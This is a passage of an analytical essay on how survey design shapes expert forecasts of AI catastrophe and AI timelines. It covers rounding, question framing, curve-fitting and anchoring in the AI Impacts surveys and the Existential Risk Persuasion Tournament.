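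In 2023 the answers from 5% to just under 10% ran from the 42nd to the 62nd percentile. If all of them were exactly 5%, about 210 people could have switched from 5% to a lower number, or about 330 to a higher one, without changing the median. In its FAQ, AI Impacts checks the effect of dropout by supposing that the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end, and that the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the single-box question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%. The check shows that a small amount of dropout would not change the published figure. But much of that stability comes from so many people giving the same answer, and their beliefs could differ more than their answers do.

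The median can also exaggerate a small difference between groups. Among researchers with at least ten years in their field, 51.4% put 5% or more on "extremely bad", so their median was at least 5%. Among those with at least twenty years, the share was 48.0%, according to AI Impacts, so their median was below 5%. A gap of 3.4 percentage points between two overlapping groups is enough to move the median off the cluster of answers at 5%.

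### What rounding costs a forecaster

Rounding loses nothing if people can't tell 4% from 6%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this for international politics in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known, from a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. They rounded the forecasts to coarser values, such as those that correspond to the verbal expressions intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts.

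The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate. This result did not depend on forecasts close to 0% or 100%, on questions that would soon be settled, or on a particular way of scoring accuracy. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that rounding to the nearest 5% made superforecasters less accurate, while ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even with rounding to the nearest 20%.

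For AI catastrophe, this is a reason to let respondents give precise numbers and to be careful about assuming that the extra digits are noise. But the AI Impacts respondents are experts in AI and mostly not in forecasting, so they may resemble the ordinary forecasters more than the superforecasters. The extra digits in their answers may therefore contain little information for rounding to remove.

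The study is much less informative about the difference between 1% and 0.01%. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy in such tournaments, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and a forecaster reports r, the error adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. Reporting 35% when the true probability is 30% adds 0.05² = 0.0025. Reporting 5% when the true probability is 1 in 30 million adds practically the same amount, even though the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.5 million rather than 1.2.

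A squared-error score barely penalizes errors within the range below 1%. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected penalty, less than a hundredth of what reporting 40% adds when the true probability is 30%. A logarithmic score penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily, and gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% when the event happens. But no scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Because people forecast the same events and updated their numbers many times, the 888,328 forecasts covered only a few hundred questions, which is far too few to test probabilities near 0.1%.

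### Does a rounded 5% rule out a negligible risk?

A researcher who rounds to the nearest 5% and writes 5% could believe anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. That range spans a factor of three, but even its low end implies that the researcher thinks the danger is real, since a 2.5% chance of extinction corresponds to 200 million expected deaths. Rounding of this kind can't turn a negligible estimate such as 0.1% into 5%, because 0.1% would round to 0.

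This reply is right about rounding, but it assumes that people round to the nearest number. Someone who writes 5% only because it sounds like "very unlikely" could believe the probability is anything above zero. Manski and Molinari's ranges would not account for this, because their answers look the same as those of someone who rounds to the nearest five.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that many respondents answer 5% when they mean less than 1%. Katja Grace asks what answers of 10% and 50% would mean if they did. Nearly half of the people who saw the general single-box question answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny chances. It would be just as strange if many researchers sincerely believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was near 5%.

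That argument makes it very likely that some of the 5% answers are sincere, but it doesn't show that nearly all of them are. A group can include people who mean 5%, people who mean 50% and people who write 5% because it sounds small. About two in five of those who answered between 5% and 10% would have to mean something lower to bring the five-box median below 5%. That is a lot of people, but not an absurd number given how far the public's answers moved when the Forecasting Research Institute changed its method.

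Suppose that a fifth of the answers to the general single-box question are 5%, and that all of them stand for a negligible chance. The median would then drop to the answer now at the 30th percentile, which is probably 1% or a little more, not to one in millions. What respondents meant by 1% would start to matter, so Grace's point that the 1% answers don't affect the median holds only if most of the 5% answers are sincere.

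Her other argument is that researchers who have spent time on the subject report similar or higher numbers. If seeing examples of rare events reliably led people to much lower estimates, these researchers should have come across such examples and lowered theirs. This is decent evidence that 5% is not just a beginner's mistake. It is weaker than it looks, though, because worried people have more reason to keep thinking about the subject, and because someone can read a lot about AI risk without ever comparing their estimate with the odds of being struck by lightning or winning the lottery.

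The survey's own data could show how many of the 5% answers for extinction come from people who distinguish 5% from smaller chances. Respondents who put extinction at 5% but other unlikely events at 1% or 0.5% have shown that they use smaller numbers when they mean them. These respondents could be compared with those who never go below 5% on any question. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the first group would have answered 5% in a different format.

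## Asking for a probability or for a year: the AI Impacts timing questions

AI Impacts has run a large experiment on answer formats as part of its survey, but with questions about timing instead of catastrophe. The main one is about high-level machine intelligence, the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and then answer in one of two forms. In the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts, they ran roughly as follows:

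- Fixed-years framing: how likely is it that high-level machine intelligence exists in 10 years, in 20 years and in 40 years?
- Fixed-probabilities framing: how many years until you expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of it existing?

The 40-year horizon is a typing error from 2016. The survey's other timing questions use 10, 20 and 50 years, but Grace and colleagues kept the 40 so that later editions would be comparable. In 2023 they randomly assigned half of the respondents to each framing, and each person kept the same framing for every timing question. The question on high-level machine intelligence had 1,714 answers. Because the split was random, a large difference between the groups must come from the framing. But nobody answered in both framings, so the survey can't show how much any individual's answers would have changed.

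### What a consistent person would answer

Imagine a respondent who thinks the chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving is the same every year, and that it reaches 50% after 30 years. The yearly chance is then about 2.3%, and the probability that it has arrived within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/30). This person's six answers should be:

| Fixed-years question | Answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Answer |
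|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in 10 years | 21% | Years until 10% | 4.6 |
| Probability in 20 years | 37% | Years until 50% | 30 |
| Probability in 40 years | 60% | Years until 90% | 100 |

No number appears in both halves of the table, so neither a reader nor a respondent can easily see that the answers agree.

The medians of two groups should also agree if everyone is consistent. Suppose the median answer for a 50% chance is 40 years. Half of the group would then put the chance within 40 years at 50% or more, so the median answer to the 40-year question should be 50%. We can therefore compare the two framings without fitting curves.

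### Later dates in the fixed-years framing

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median forecast depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The 2023 medians come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the survey's data.

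| High-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10%, 50% and 90% | 15, 40, 100 | 5, 20, 50 |
| Probability in 10, 20 and 40 years | 1%, 10%, 30% | 10%, 30%, 50% |

In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, while the fixed-years group put them at 10 and 40 years. When Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers into a curve, the 50% point came after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 for the fixed-years group. They report that fixed-years answers were systematically later in 2022 as well, but don't give separate figures.

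The gap varied a lot between occupations. The next table uses the 2016 medians wherever the two framings share a date. The third column shows the probability that the fixed-probabilities group attached to that date.

| When machines could do the job | Date | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
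| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| All occupations | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

For truck drivers, the two groups agreed about the next ten years and differed modestly after that. For AI researchers, whose job the respondents presumably understood best, the groups' probabilities differed by a factor of five. The gap was still wide for retail salespeople in 2023. According to Adamczewski's figures, the median fixed-years respondent gave an even chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the even chance at 2043 or earlier.

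The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, for which the pattern is less consistent. For 15 of them, the fixed-probabilities group's median answer for a 50% chance was exactly 10 years. The fixed-years group put less than 50% on that date for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and more for three. This difference is in the expected direction but small. The gap is much clearer at higher probabilities. The fixed-probabilities group expected 28 of the 32 tasks to be at least 90% likely within 20 years, while the fixed-years group gave a median below 90% for 21 of those 28.

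AI Impacts also found the framing effect when it tested its questions on workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence modest. In 2016 the effect was only just statistically significant for high-level machine intelligence, with a p-value of 0.044 in a regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The regression coefficient corresponds to about 29% fewer years in the fixed-probabilities framing. The respondent's region of undergraduate study made a larger difference than the framing.

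### Two surveys with a different pattern

Not every survey shows this gap. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both framings to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel. Their paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), reports no significant difference between the framings in the median forecast after fitting curves (p = 0.882).

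Their raw medians suggest why. Researchers who named a year gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. A straight line between the first two points gives 18% for 2034, but researchers asked about 2034 said 25%. For 2100 they said 70%, compared with the other group's 90%. The fixed-years answers were therefore higher for the near date and lower for the distant one, so the two curves crossed near the middle. The public's answers followed the same pattern. A test of only the middle of each person's curve would miss this difference.

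The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* offers a looser comparison, from a survey launched in April 2026. A benchmark from the evaluation group METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, in hours of a human expert's time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey launched. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but gave 2030 as the year with an even chance of reaching 8 hours. The first forecast implies that the figure will more than double in about eight months, and the second that it will take at least three more years to do so again. The experts may have expected progress to slow. But if the form of the question is responsible, it worked in the opposite direction here, since asking for a year produced the more cautious forecast.

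### From three answers to a headline year

News reports rarely mention the two framings, because AI Impacts combines them into a single forecast. Before combining them, the researchers clean the data. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Seven of these people gave fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, so they probably thought they were meant to divide up 100 points. In the other framing, some respondents entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years.

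Each remaining set of three answers is then fitted with a gamma curve, a standard way to describe waiting times. The chance of the event happening at time t is proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ), where k sets the curve's shape and θ sets how far it stretches over time. If k is 1, the curve describes a constant yearly chance, as in the example of the consistent respondent. A computer picks the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points.

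The final step is to average the heights of everyone's curves at each year. The headline year is the one in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people each believe in a constant yearly chance, and put the even chance at 10, 30 and 90 years. The average of their curves differs from the curve of the middle person:

| | Middle person | Average of the three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% | 4.6 | 3.3 |
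| Years until 50% | 30 | 27 |
| Years until 90% | 100 | 166 |

The person with early dates makes the average curve start earlier, and the person with late dates makes it end later. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he compared in the 2023 data. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most for probabilities far from 50%.

Adamczewski also tried curves that pass through all three points, and they barely changed the combined forecast. But the gamma curves can be badly wrong for individuals. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a date 150 years away, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The worst errors were always at the 10% or the 90% point, because squared error penalizes a five-point miss near 99% no more than one near 50%. Such errors largely cancel out in a group average, but they are a reason not to read a one-in-a-thousand chance off any individual's fitted curve.

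The published 2023 result gives an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites that year while warning that framing affects such surveys. Adamczewski's preferred analysis puts the even-chance year at 2073. Almost all of the difference comes from pooling the question with a similar one about automating all occupations, whose different wording produces much later dates. His other changes had little effect on the even-chance year for either question.

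The headline year would be 2040 using only the fixed-probabilities answers and 2057 using only the fixed-years answers. This 17-year gap is larger than the widely reported 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The framing does not explain that drop, because Grace and colleagues gave both framings equal weight in both years. They also found a significant drop among the fixed-probabilities respondents alone. The surveys can therefore show a sound trend even if the year itself is uncertain, as long as the researchers keep asking in the same way.

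Equal weighting is a compromise between two groups that disagree, and few people in either group may hold the resulting view. Adamczewski mentions that purists might prefer to call expert opinion undefined or unstable, but argues that a useful summary still has to combine the framings.

### Why the answers might differ

The dates in the question may act as anchors. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years may take this as the range that the researchers consider sensible, much as television viewers did with a list of viewing times. They would then expect distant milestones too soon and near ones too late. This fits the results for folding laundry, which the fixed-probabilities group put at an even chance after 5.5 years, earlier than any date offered to the fixed-years group. However, anchoring does not explain the results for the automation of all occupations. The fixed-probabilities group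 put the even chance for that at 90 years in 2016, so a list ending at 50 years should have pulled the fixed-years group towards earlier dates, but their answers were later.

Trouble with small percentages might also explain the gap between the two framings. If people overstate small chances, the fixed-years framing should produce higher probabilities for distant milestones and so earlier dates, but for most of them it produced later dates. Later dates would fit if people understate small chances, perhaps by rounding them to zero. In 2016 the median answer for AI researchers losing their jobs to machines within ten years was 0%. However, the gap also appears where no small percentages are involved, such as the 60% and 90% for retail salespeople.

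A more general reluctance to give extreme percentages would raise low answers and lower high ones, flattening the fixed-years curve. That matches the survey on subjective experience and the narrow tasks, where the gap was clearest at high probabilities. It doesn't fit the most distant milestones, where the fixed-years answers were lower even at the bottom of the scale (3% instead of 10% for all occupations).

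Alternatively, the fixed-probabilities framing may cause the distortion, because people avoid extreme dates. Someone who ought to write 300 years might feel silly and write 100, which would make the answers too early. This would explain the direction of the gap and should matter most for distant events. But many respondents were willing to write large numbers. In 2023, about 15% gave 500 years or more for a 90% chance of automating all occupations. The framings also disagreed about laundry, which doesn't require an extreme date. It was 90% likely within 10 years in one framing and 55% likely in the other.

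The fixed-probabilities question also seems to imply that the event will happen. Someone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 70% chance of ever existing can't name a year for 90%, but the form has a blank for one. AI Impacts accepted a typed "never", which Grace and colleagues replaced with 100 million years. Few respondents seem to have typed it, since the mean answer for a 90% chance was 457,000 years, which implies that at most about one in 220 had the 100-million-year value. Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), had a box marked "never" beside years up to 5000.

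Dreksler and colleagues did not offer "never" as an answer and warned that this may have made the dates too early when they asked for a year. In a separate question, the average researcher put a 29% chance on AI never having subjective experience, so many of them could not have given a truthful year for 90%. Presupposing that the event will happen would explain why the gap between the two formats is often widest at high probabilities, and it fits the direction of the gap throughout. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, since few AI researchers can have doubted that machines would eventually fold it.

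None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and several may apply at once. A simple experiment could isolate the effect of the dates by asking one group about 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 50 and 100. If dates work as anchors, the two groups should give different probabilities for 20 years. Adding a "never" box for a random half of the fixed-probabilities group would test whether presupposing that the event will happen affects the answers.

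### A comparison on questions with known outcomes

The survey can't show which framing is more accurate, because the events both groups forecast had not yet happened. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the forecasting literature had documented differences between the two framings but gave no clear guidance on their accuracy.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues made a similar comparison with questions that were settled soon afterwards. They recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on 31 May 2024. In the fixed-values format, people divided 100 points among five ranges, from "less than 80" roubles to "95 or more". In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the values that they thought the rate had a 5%,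 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Participants answered two of the five sets of questions in both formats, several surveys apart.

The researchers wanted to know how reliably each format identifies good forecasters. The fixed-probabilities format did much better:

| | Fixed values | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and the fifth survey | 0.26 | 0.58 |
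| Share of variation in accuracy explained by the person's results in three other surveys | 17% | 66% |
| Internal consistency of the six questions in a set (1 is the maximum) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

These numbers measure reliability, which is different from accuracy. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high still ranks people correctly by weight. Similarly, an answer format could identify the best forecasters while making everyone's forecasts too early.

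The study can't compare the two formats' accuracy directly because Zhu and colleagues scored them with different measures. Part of the reliability advantage may come from the scoring. In their simulations, good and bad forecasters got similar scores in the fixed-values format when the outcome was unsurprising. When the outcome was very surprising, only poor forecasters who had bet on an extreme range could get a perfect score. Both effects make skill harder to recognise, regardless of what people believed.

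In the fixed-probabilities format, some people gave values that fell as the probabilities rose, or rose and then fell, which suggests that they had not understood the task. The questions also differ from those of AI Impacts. An exchange rate will have some value on the chosen day, whereas a machine that can do every task may never exist, and dividing points among five ranges is a different task from giving three separate probabilities. The lowest fixed probability was 5%, so the results don't show how either format performs for chances of one in a thousand.

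A direct test would turn both kinds of AI Impacts answers into curves and, as the narrow tasks become feasible or miss their dates, score the curves by the same rule. But if AI progresses faster than most researchers expected, the fixed-probabilities answers will score better just because they give earlier dates, much as the survivors-per-death answers scored better for diseases that kill few people.

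### What this means for catastrophe by 2100

Most catastrophe questions use a fixed date, often 2100. If the AI Impacts pattern held for them, asking for a year instead would produce higher risk estimates, but no survey has shown this. The timing gap also doesn't measure the error in catastrophe estimates, because it comes from questions about other events, mostly with much larger probabilities, and neither format is known to give the right answer.

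If the effect did carry over, halving the time to reach any given probability would roughly double the probability by a fixed date, assuming a small risk that is constant over time. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 would become 0.76%, and the AI experts' 3% would become 5.9%. The ratio could be larger, since the 2016 answers differed by a factor of three for all occupations and a factor of five for AI researchers. Even a fivefold change would be much smaller than the 600,000-fold change in the public's estimate for AI.

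The timing gap may also affect catastrophe estimates indirectly. Someone might multiply the chance that very advanced AI exists by a certain date by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the 2023 medians for 20 years ahead give a result of 1.5% using the fixed-years group's answer and 2.5% using the fixed-probabilities group's. For 2100 the possible effect is smaller, because most forecasters expect advanced AI by then. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence: 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Raising the last figure to 100% would lift an estimate of 0.38% only to 0.51%, if the danger from such AI stayed the same. This calculation ignores the extra years that earlier arrival would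 leave for something to go wrong.

The same tournament also asked for the date of advanced AI, but it defined advanced AI differently in that question, so comparing the two can't test the effect of framing. Its question on the year of human extinction can't do so well either, unless the answers give the year by which extinction reaches a probability as small as the ones people give for 2100. The superforecasters put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%. At a constant yearly risk, the chance of extinction would reach 50% after about 5,400 years on the superforecasters' estimate and about 870 years on the experts'. A forecast about the year 7400 depends on so many other assumptions that we could learn little from it about the risk this century. The extinction question also covers all causes, not just AI.

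A proper comparison would split a group at random. One half would give the probability that AI causes extinction by 2050 and by 2100, and the other half would give the years by which that probability reaches 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The second form would need a "never" box. It would also have the same problem as the lists, since respondents may take 0.1%, 1% and 5% as the reasonable values.

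## Earlier estimates as anchors: the tournament's experts and superforecasters

Respondents can also pick up numbers from background reading. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk: four of exactly 5%, and others of "1 in 10", "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ended up at 3%, and one critic suspected that the experts had been afraid to stray far from the list. A participant who had put the risk at 22% thought that many others had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, which the material mentioned, as the most alarmed view available and had not wanted to go above it. The critic's explanation implies that the list probably raised the estimates, while the participant's implies that it held some of them down.

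### How far an anchor moves an estimate

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The random number on the wheel strongly influenced their answers. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, describe four explanations for such effects. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little. The anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it, or it may change how large other numbers feel, so that 0.1% seems tiny after 5%. People may also take the number as a hint from the researcher. This last explanation fits the tournament better than the wheel, because specialists' estimates are a believable hint.

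Holm and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 732 Americans, who estimated the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in Rome on a Saturday in February 2023. Most first said whether the average price was above or below a given figure, either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average directly. Others drew a histogram that divided the rooms among 16 price ranges, and the researchers calculated an average from it.

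| | After seeing $134 | After seeing $546 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate of the average | $292 | $481 | $189 |
| Average calculated from the histogram | $339 | $418 | about $80 |

The difference was 1.05 standard deviations for direct estimates and 0.75 for histograms. The anchoring index, which divides the shift in the median answer by the difference between the anchors, was 0.53 for direct estimates and 0.16 for histograms. An index of 0.53 means that the median rose by 53 cents for every extra dollar in the anchor. Asking for a whole distribution therefore weakened the anchor's effect considerably but did not remove it. The researchers found no significant differences in how much the anchor affected different kinds of people.

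The true average was $279.50. People who saw no anchor and drew a histogram gave an average of $363, so the low anchor moved answers closer to the truth and the high one moved them further from it. Similarly, a list of estimates near 5% could make forecasts of AI extinction more or less accurate, depending on the true risk.

In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) studied predictions of future events, which are closer to the tournament's questions. They used a mobile game, Play the Future, whose players predict things like the weather, stock prices and flight times, and receive points and feedback on their accuracy. Some players saw a factual hint containing a number, which served as an anchor. In additional experiments, the hint was a prediction by a named member of the game's team. Yasseri and Reher found a positive but complex relationship between the anchors and the bias in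 players' predictions. Players were equally susceptible whatever their gender, level of engagement or previous performance.

Anchors can also have a lasting effect. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports an effect that was still present 10 to 14 days after people saw the anchor, although the few earlier studies of how long anchoring lasts gave mixed results.

But forecasters don't always follow the numbers they see. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014) describes a market in which a random half of the forecasters had to give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate before they could change the market's probability. Their best estimates differed significantly from the first changes they then made, which suggests that they had not anchored on the market's probability when they gave their estimates and moved towards it only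 afterwards. The paper also argues that the influence of earlier forecasts should not count as a bias, because it did not make the forecasts less accurate. Much the same could be true of the tournament's list of earlier estimates. Unlike a wheel-of-fortune number shown before a question about Africa, a specialist's estimate of AI risk may contain some relevant information, so it is reasonable to give it some weight.

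### Did the first forecasts come before the list?

The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast privately, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people made their first forecasts before seeing anyone else's in the tournament, but that doesn't cover the list, whose estimates came from earlier publications. The list was part of the question's documentation, so people could probably read it before they first answered, though the timing is uncertain.

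Some participants would have known the figures even if the documentation had not listed them. Karger remembered an expert who said they had based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Another participant recalled that some teammates had copied the structure of a well-known estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and filled in their own numbers.

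The scoring gave participants another reason to keep earlier estimates in mind. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. A list of earlier estimates is a sensible guide to what other people will say. Participants also gave their own forecasts, which were used to calculate the published medians, and someone who has just used the list to predict other people's answers may find it hard to ignore when giving their own.

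Karger was not very worried that the tournament's experts were an unusual group, because their estimates were so similar to those in earlier studies. But if the experts knew the earlier estimates, the similarity does not independently confirm that they were typical.

### From 6% to 3%, and from 0.5% to 0.38%

The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If participants saw the list only after their first forecasts, it can't have caused the experts' 6%. The experts' median then moved from just above 5% to well below it, and the superforecasters' median, already far below 5%, moved further away.

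If everyone saw the list first, both groups saw the same seven numbers, yet one group's median was 6% and the other's was 0.5%, so the list alone can't explain the gap. An anchor that affects both groups equally should bring their answers closer together. Suppose that everyone's answer is halfway between their own belief and 5% on a logarithmic scale. The final medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters would then correspond to beliefs of 1.8% and 0.029%. The experts' answer is eight times the superforecasters', but their belief would be 62 times as high. So if the list did influence both groups, they may have disagreed more than the published figures suggest.

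The fall from 6% to 3% is weak evidence about anchoring in either case. By the later stages, participants had seen each other's forecasts, and far more experts than superforecasters had dropped out. Karger also said news during the tournament might have made the experts less worried. The change was statistically significant, but he warned against relying on that because the calculation treats the forecasts as independent, and participants had been discussing them for months.

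### Resistance, selection and real disagreement

The critic who raised the problem answered the objection that both groups saw the same list by arguing that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors. The linear formula for partition dependence, with an anchor of 5% in place of the equal share, gives the difference in resistance this would require. Someone who puts weight w on the anchor can't answer less than 5% × w. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% therefore allows a weight of at most 0.076 for the middle person, who would have to be almost immune to the anchor. If the experts privately believed 0.38% too, they would need a weight of 0.57 to reach 3%, which is believable because it is close to the 0.53 in the hotel experiment.

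There is little evidence that forecasting skill makes people immune to anchoring. In the mobile game, players who had done well before were just as susceptible as the others, though this doesn't directly test superforecasters, who are a much more select group. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025, so superforecasters don't seem to have had a general advantage on these subjects.

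The critic also suggested that superforecasters noticed that the estimates came mostly from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Someone who discounts the list for this reason is evaluating evidence, because seven estimates by people who read each other's work are weaker evidence than seven independent ones.

Selection is another possible explanation. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and to volunteer for a four-month tournament about them. But selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to join because they thought the experts were wrong. If many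 others stayed away for that reason, the typical superforecaster puts the risk even lower than 0.38%.

The forecasts on other subjects are the best evidence that the experts and superforecasters really disagreed. The table compares the two groups' median forecasts for extinction by 2100. The expert figures come from Karger's interview, and the superforecaster figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

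| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.074% | 6.8 |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |

The gap between the groups is almost as wide for nuclear war as for AI, and a list of AI estimates can't easily explain the gap for nuclear war. The AI experts also gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Different views of how powerful AI will become could affect the answers about both extinction and growth, but an anchor of 5% for extinction would not produce an answer of 25% about growth.

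For asteroids and other natural causes, the experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two groups generally agreed where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened. This rules out the idea that experts exaggerate every risk, but not anchoring, because people who can calculate an answer from past impacts have less need for someone else's estimate.

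The gap for AI also narrowed for later dates. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030 (0.02% and 0.0001%), 37 times for 2050 (1.1% and 0.03%) and 8 times for 2100. A shared anchor could cause this, since published estimates of AI risk mostly concern 2070 or later and would pull the groups together mainly on the 2100 question. But the gap would also narrow if the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI will become dangerous.

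The institute's later project tested whether more discussion would narrow the gap between AI sceptics, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and people whose median estimate was 25%. The 22 participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject but converged very little. The institute then looked for short-term questions whose answers might change their minds, but even the best of these was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The size of the gap is unsurprising because the project chose people who disagreed, but its persistence suggests that a number in the reading material was not its only cause.

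Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants failed to agree because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing they could not be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. That overestimate could reflect anchoring outside the tournament, if people who mostly hear figures of 5% or 10% come to think of them as normal. It could also reflect the tendency to assume that others share one's opinions.

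### Very small percentages

Like their 2030 forecast, the superforecasters' medians for other extinction risks suggest that the percent format need not prevent small answers. Their median was 0.074% for nuclear extinction, or about 1 in 1,350, and 0.0043% for extinction from natural causes, or about 1 in 23,000. Their median for AI was 88 times their median for natural causes, which include asteroids. The experts also gave very small percentages for extinction from natural causes and for extinction from AI by 2030.

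This argument has a limit, because forecasters can look up the risk from asteroids but not the risk from AI. A forecaster can convert published estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth into 0.004% without any feeling for small numbers. The same person may handle decimals well and still have no idea whether their worry about AI amounts to 0.4% or 0.004%.

### One in a million, 37% and zero

Individual forecasts varied enormously around the medians. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) analysed 163 forecasts of extinction caused by AI, with experts and superforecasters combined. He left out seven forecasts of exactly zero and converted the rest into yearly risks. The next table converts his figures back into the total risk from 2023 to 2100.

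| Forecasts above zero | Risk of extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | about 1 in 1 million |
| Median | 1.0% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

In yearly terms, the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th. Some of this spread may reflect carelessness. One participant remembered seeing people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

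The list could have shifted the tournament participants' estimates even though they were spread so widely and not clustered near 5%. In the hotel experiment, anchors moved the answers of people who drew histograms up or down as a group, but these people disagreed about as much as they did without an anchor. The standard deviation of the average price across individuals was about $100 without an anchor, $90 with the low one and $106 with the high one.

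Seven people gave AI extinction a probability of zero, and six of them were superforecasters. There were also ten zeros for nuclear extinction and nine for extinction from natural causes. Grilo thinks these people meant that the risk was astronomically low, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. Recording a tiny probability as zero hardly affects a mean or a median, but a geometric mean multiplies the answers together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Grilo therefore had to exclude the zeros.

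Excluding the zeros also removes some of the most sceptical people, which raises the average. The size of the effect depends on what the zeros meant:

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Geometric mean, 2023 to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 0.43% |
| Counted as 1 in 1 million | 0.30% |
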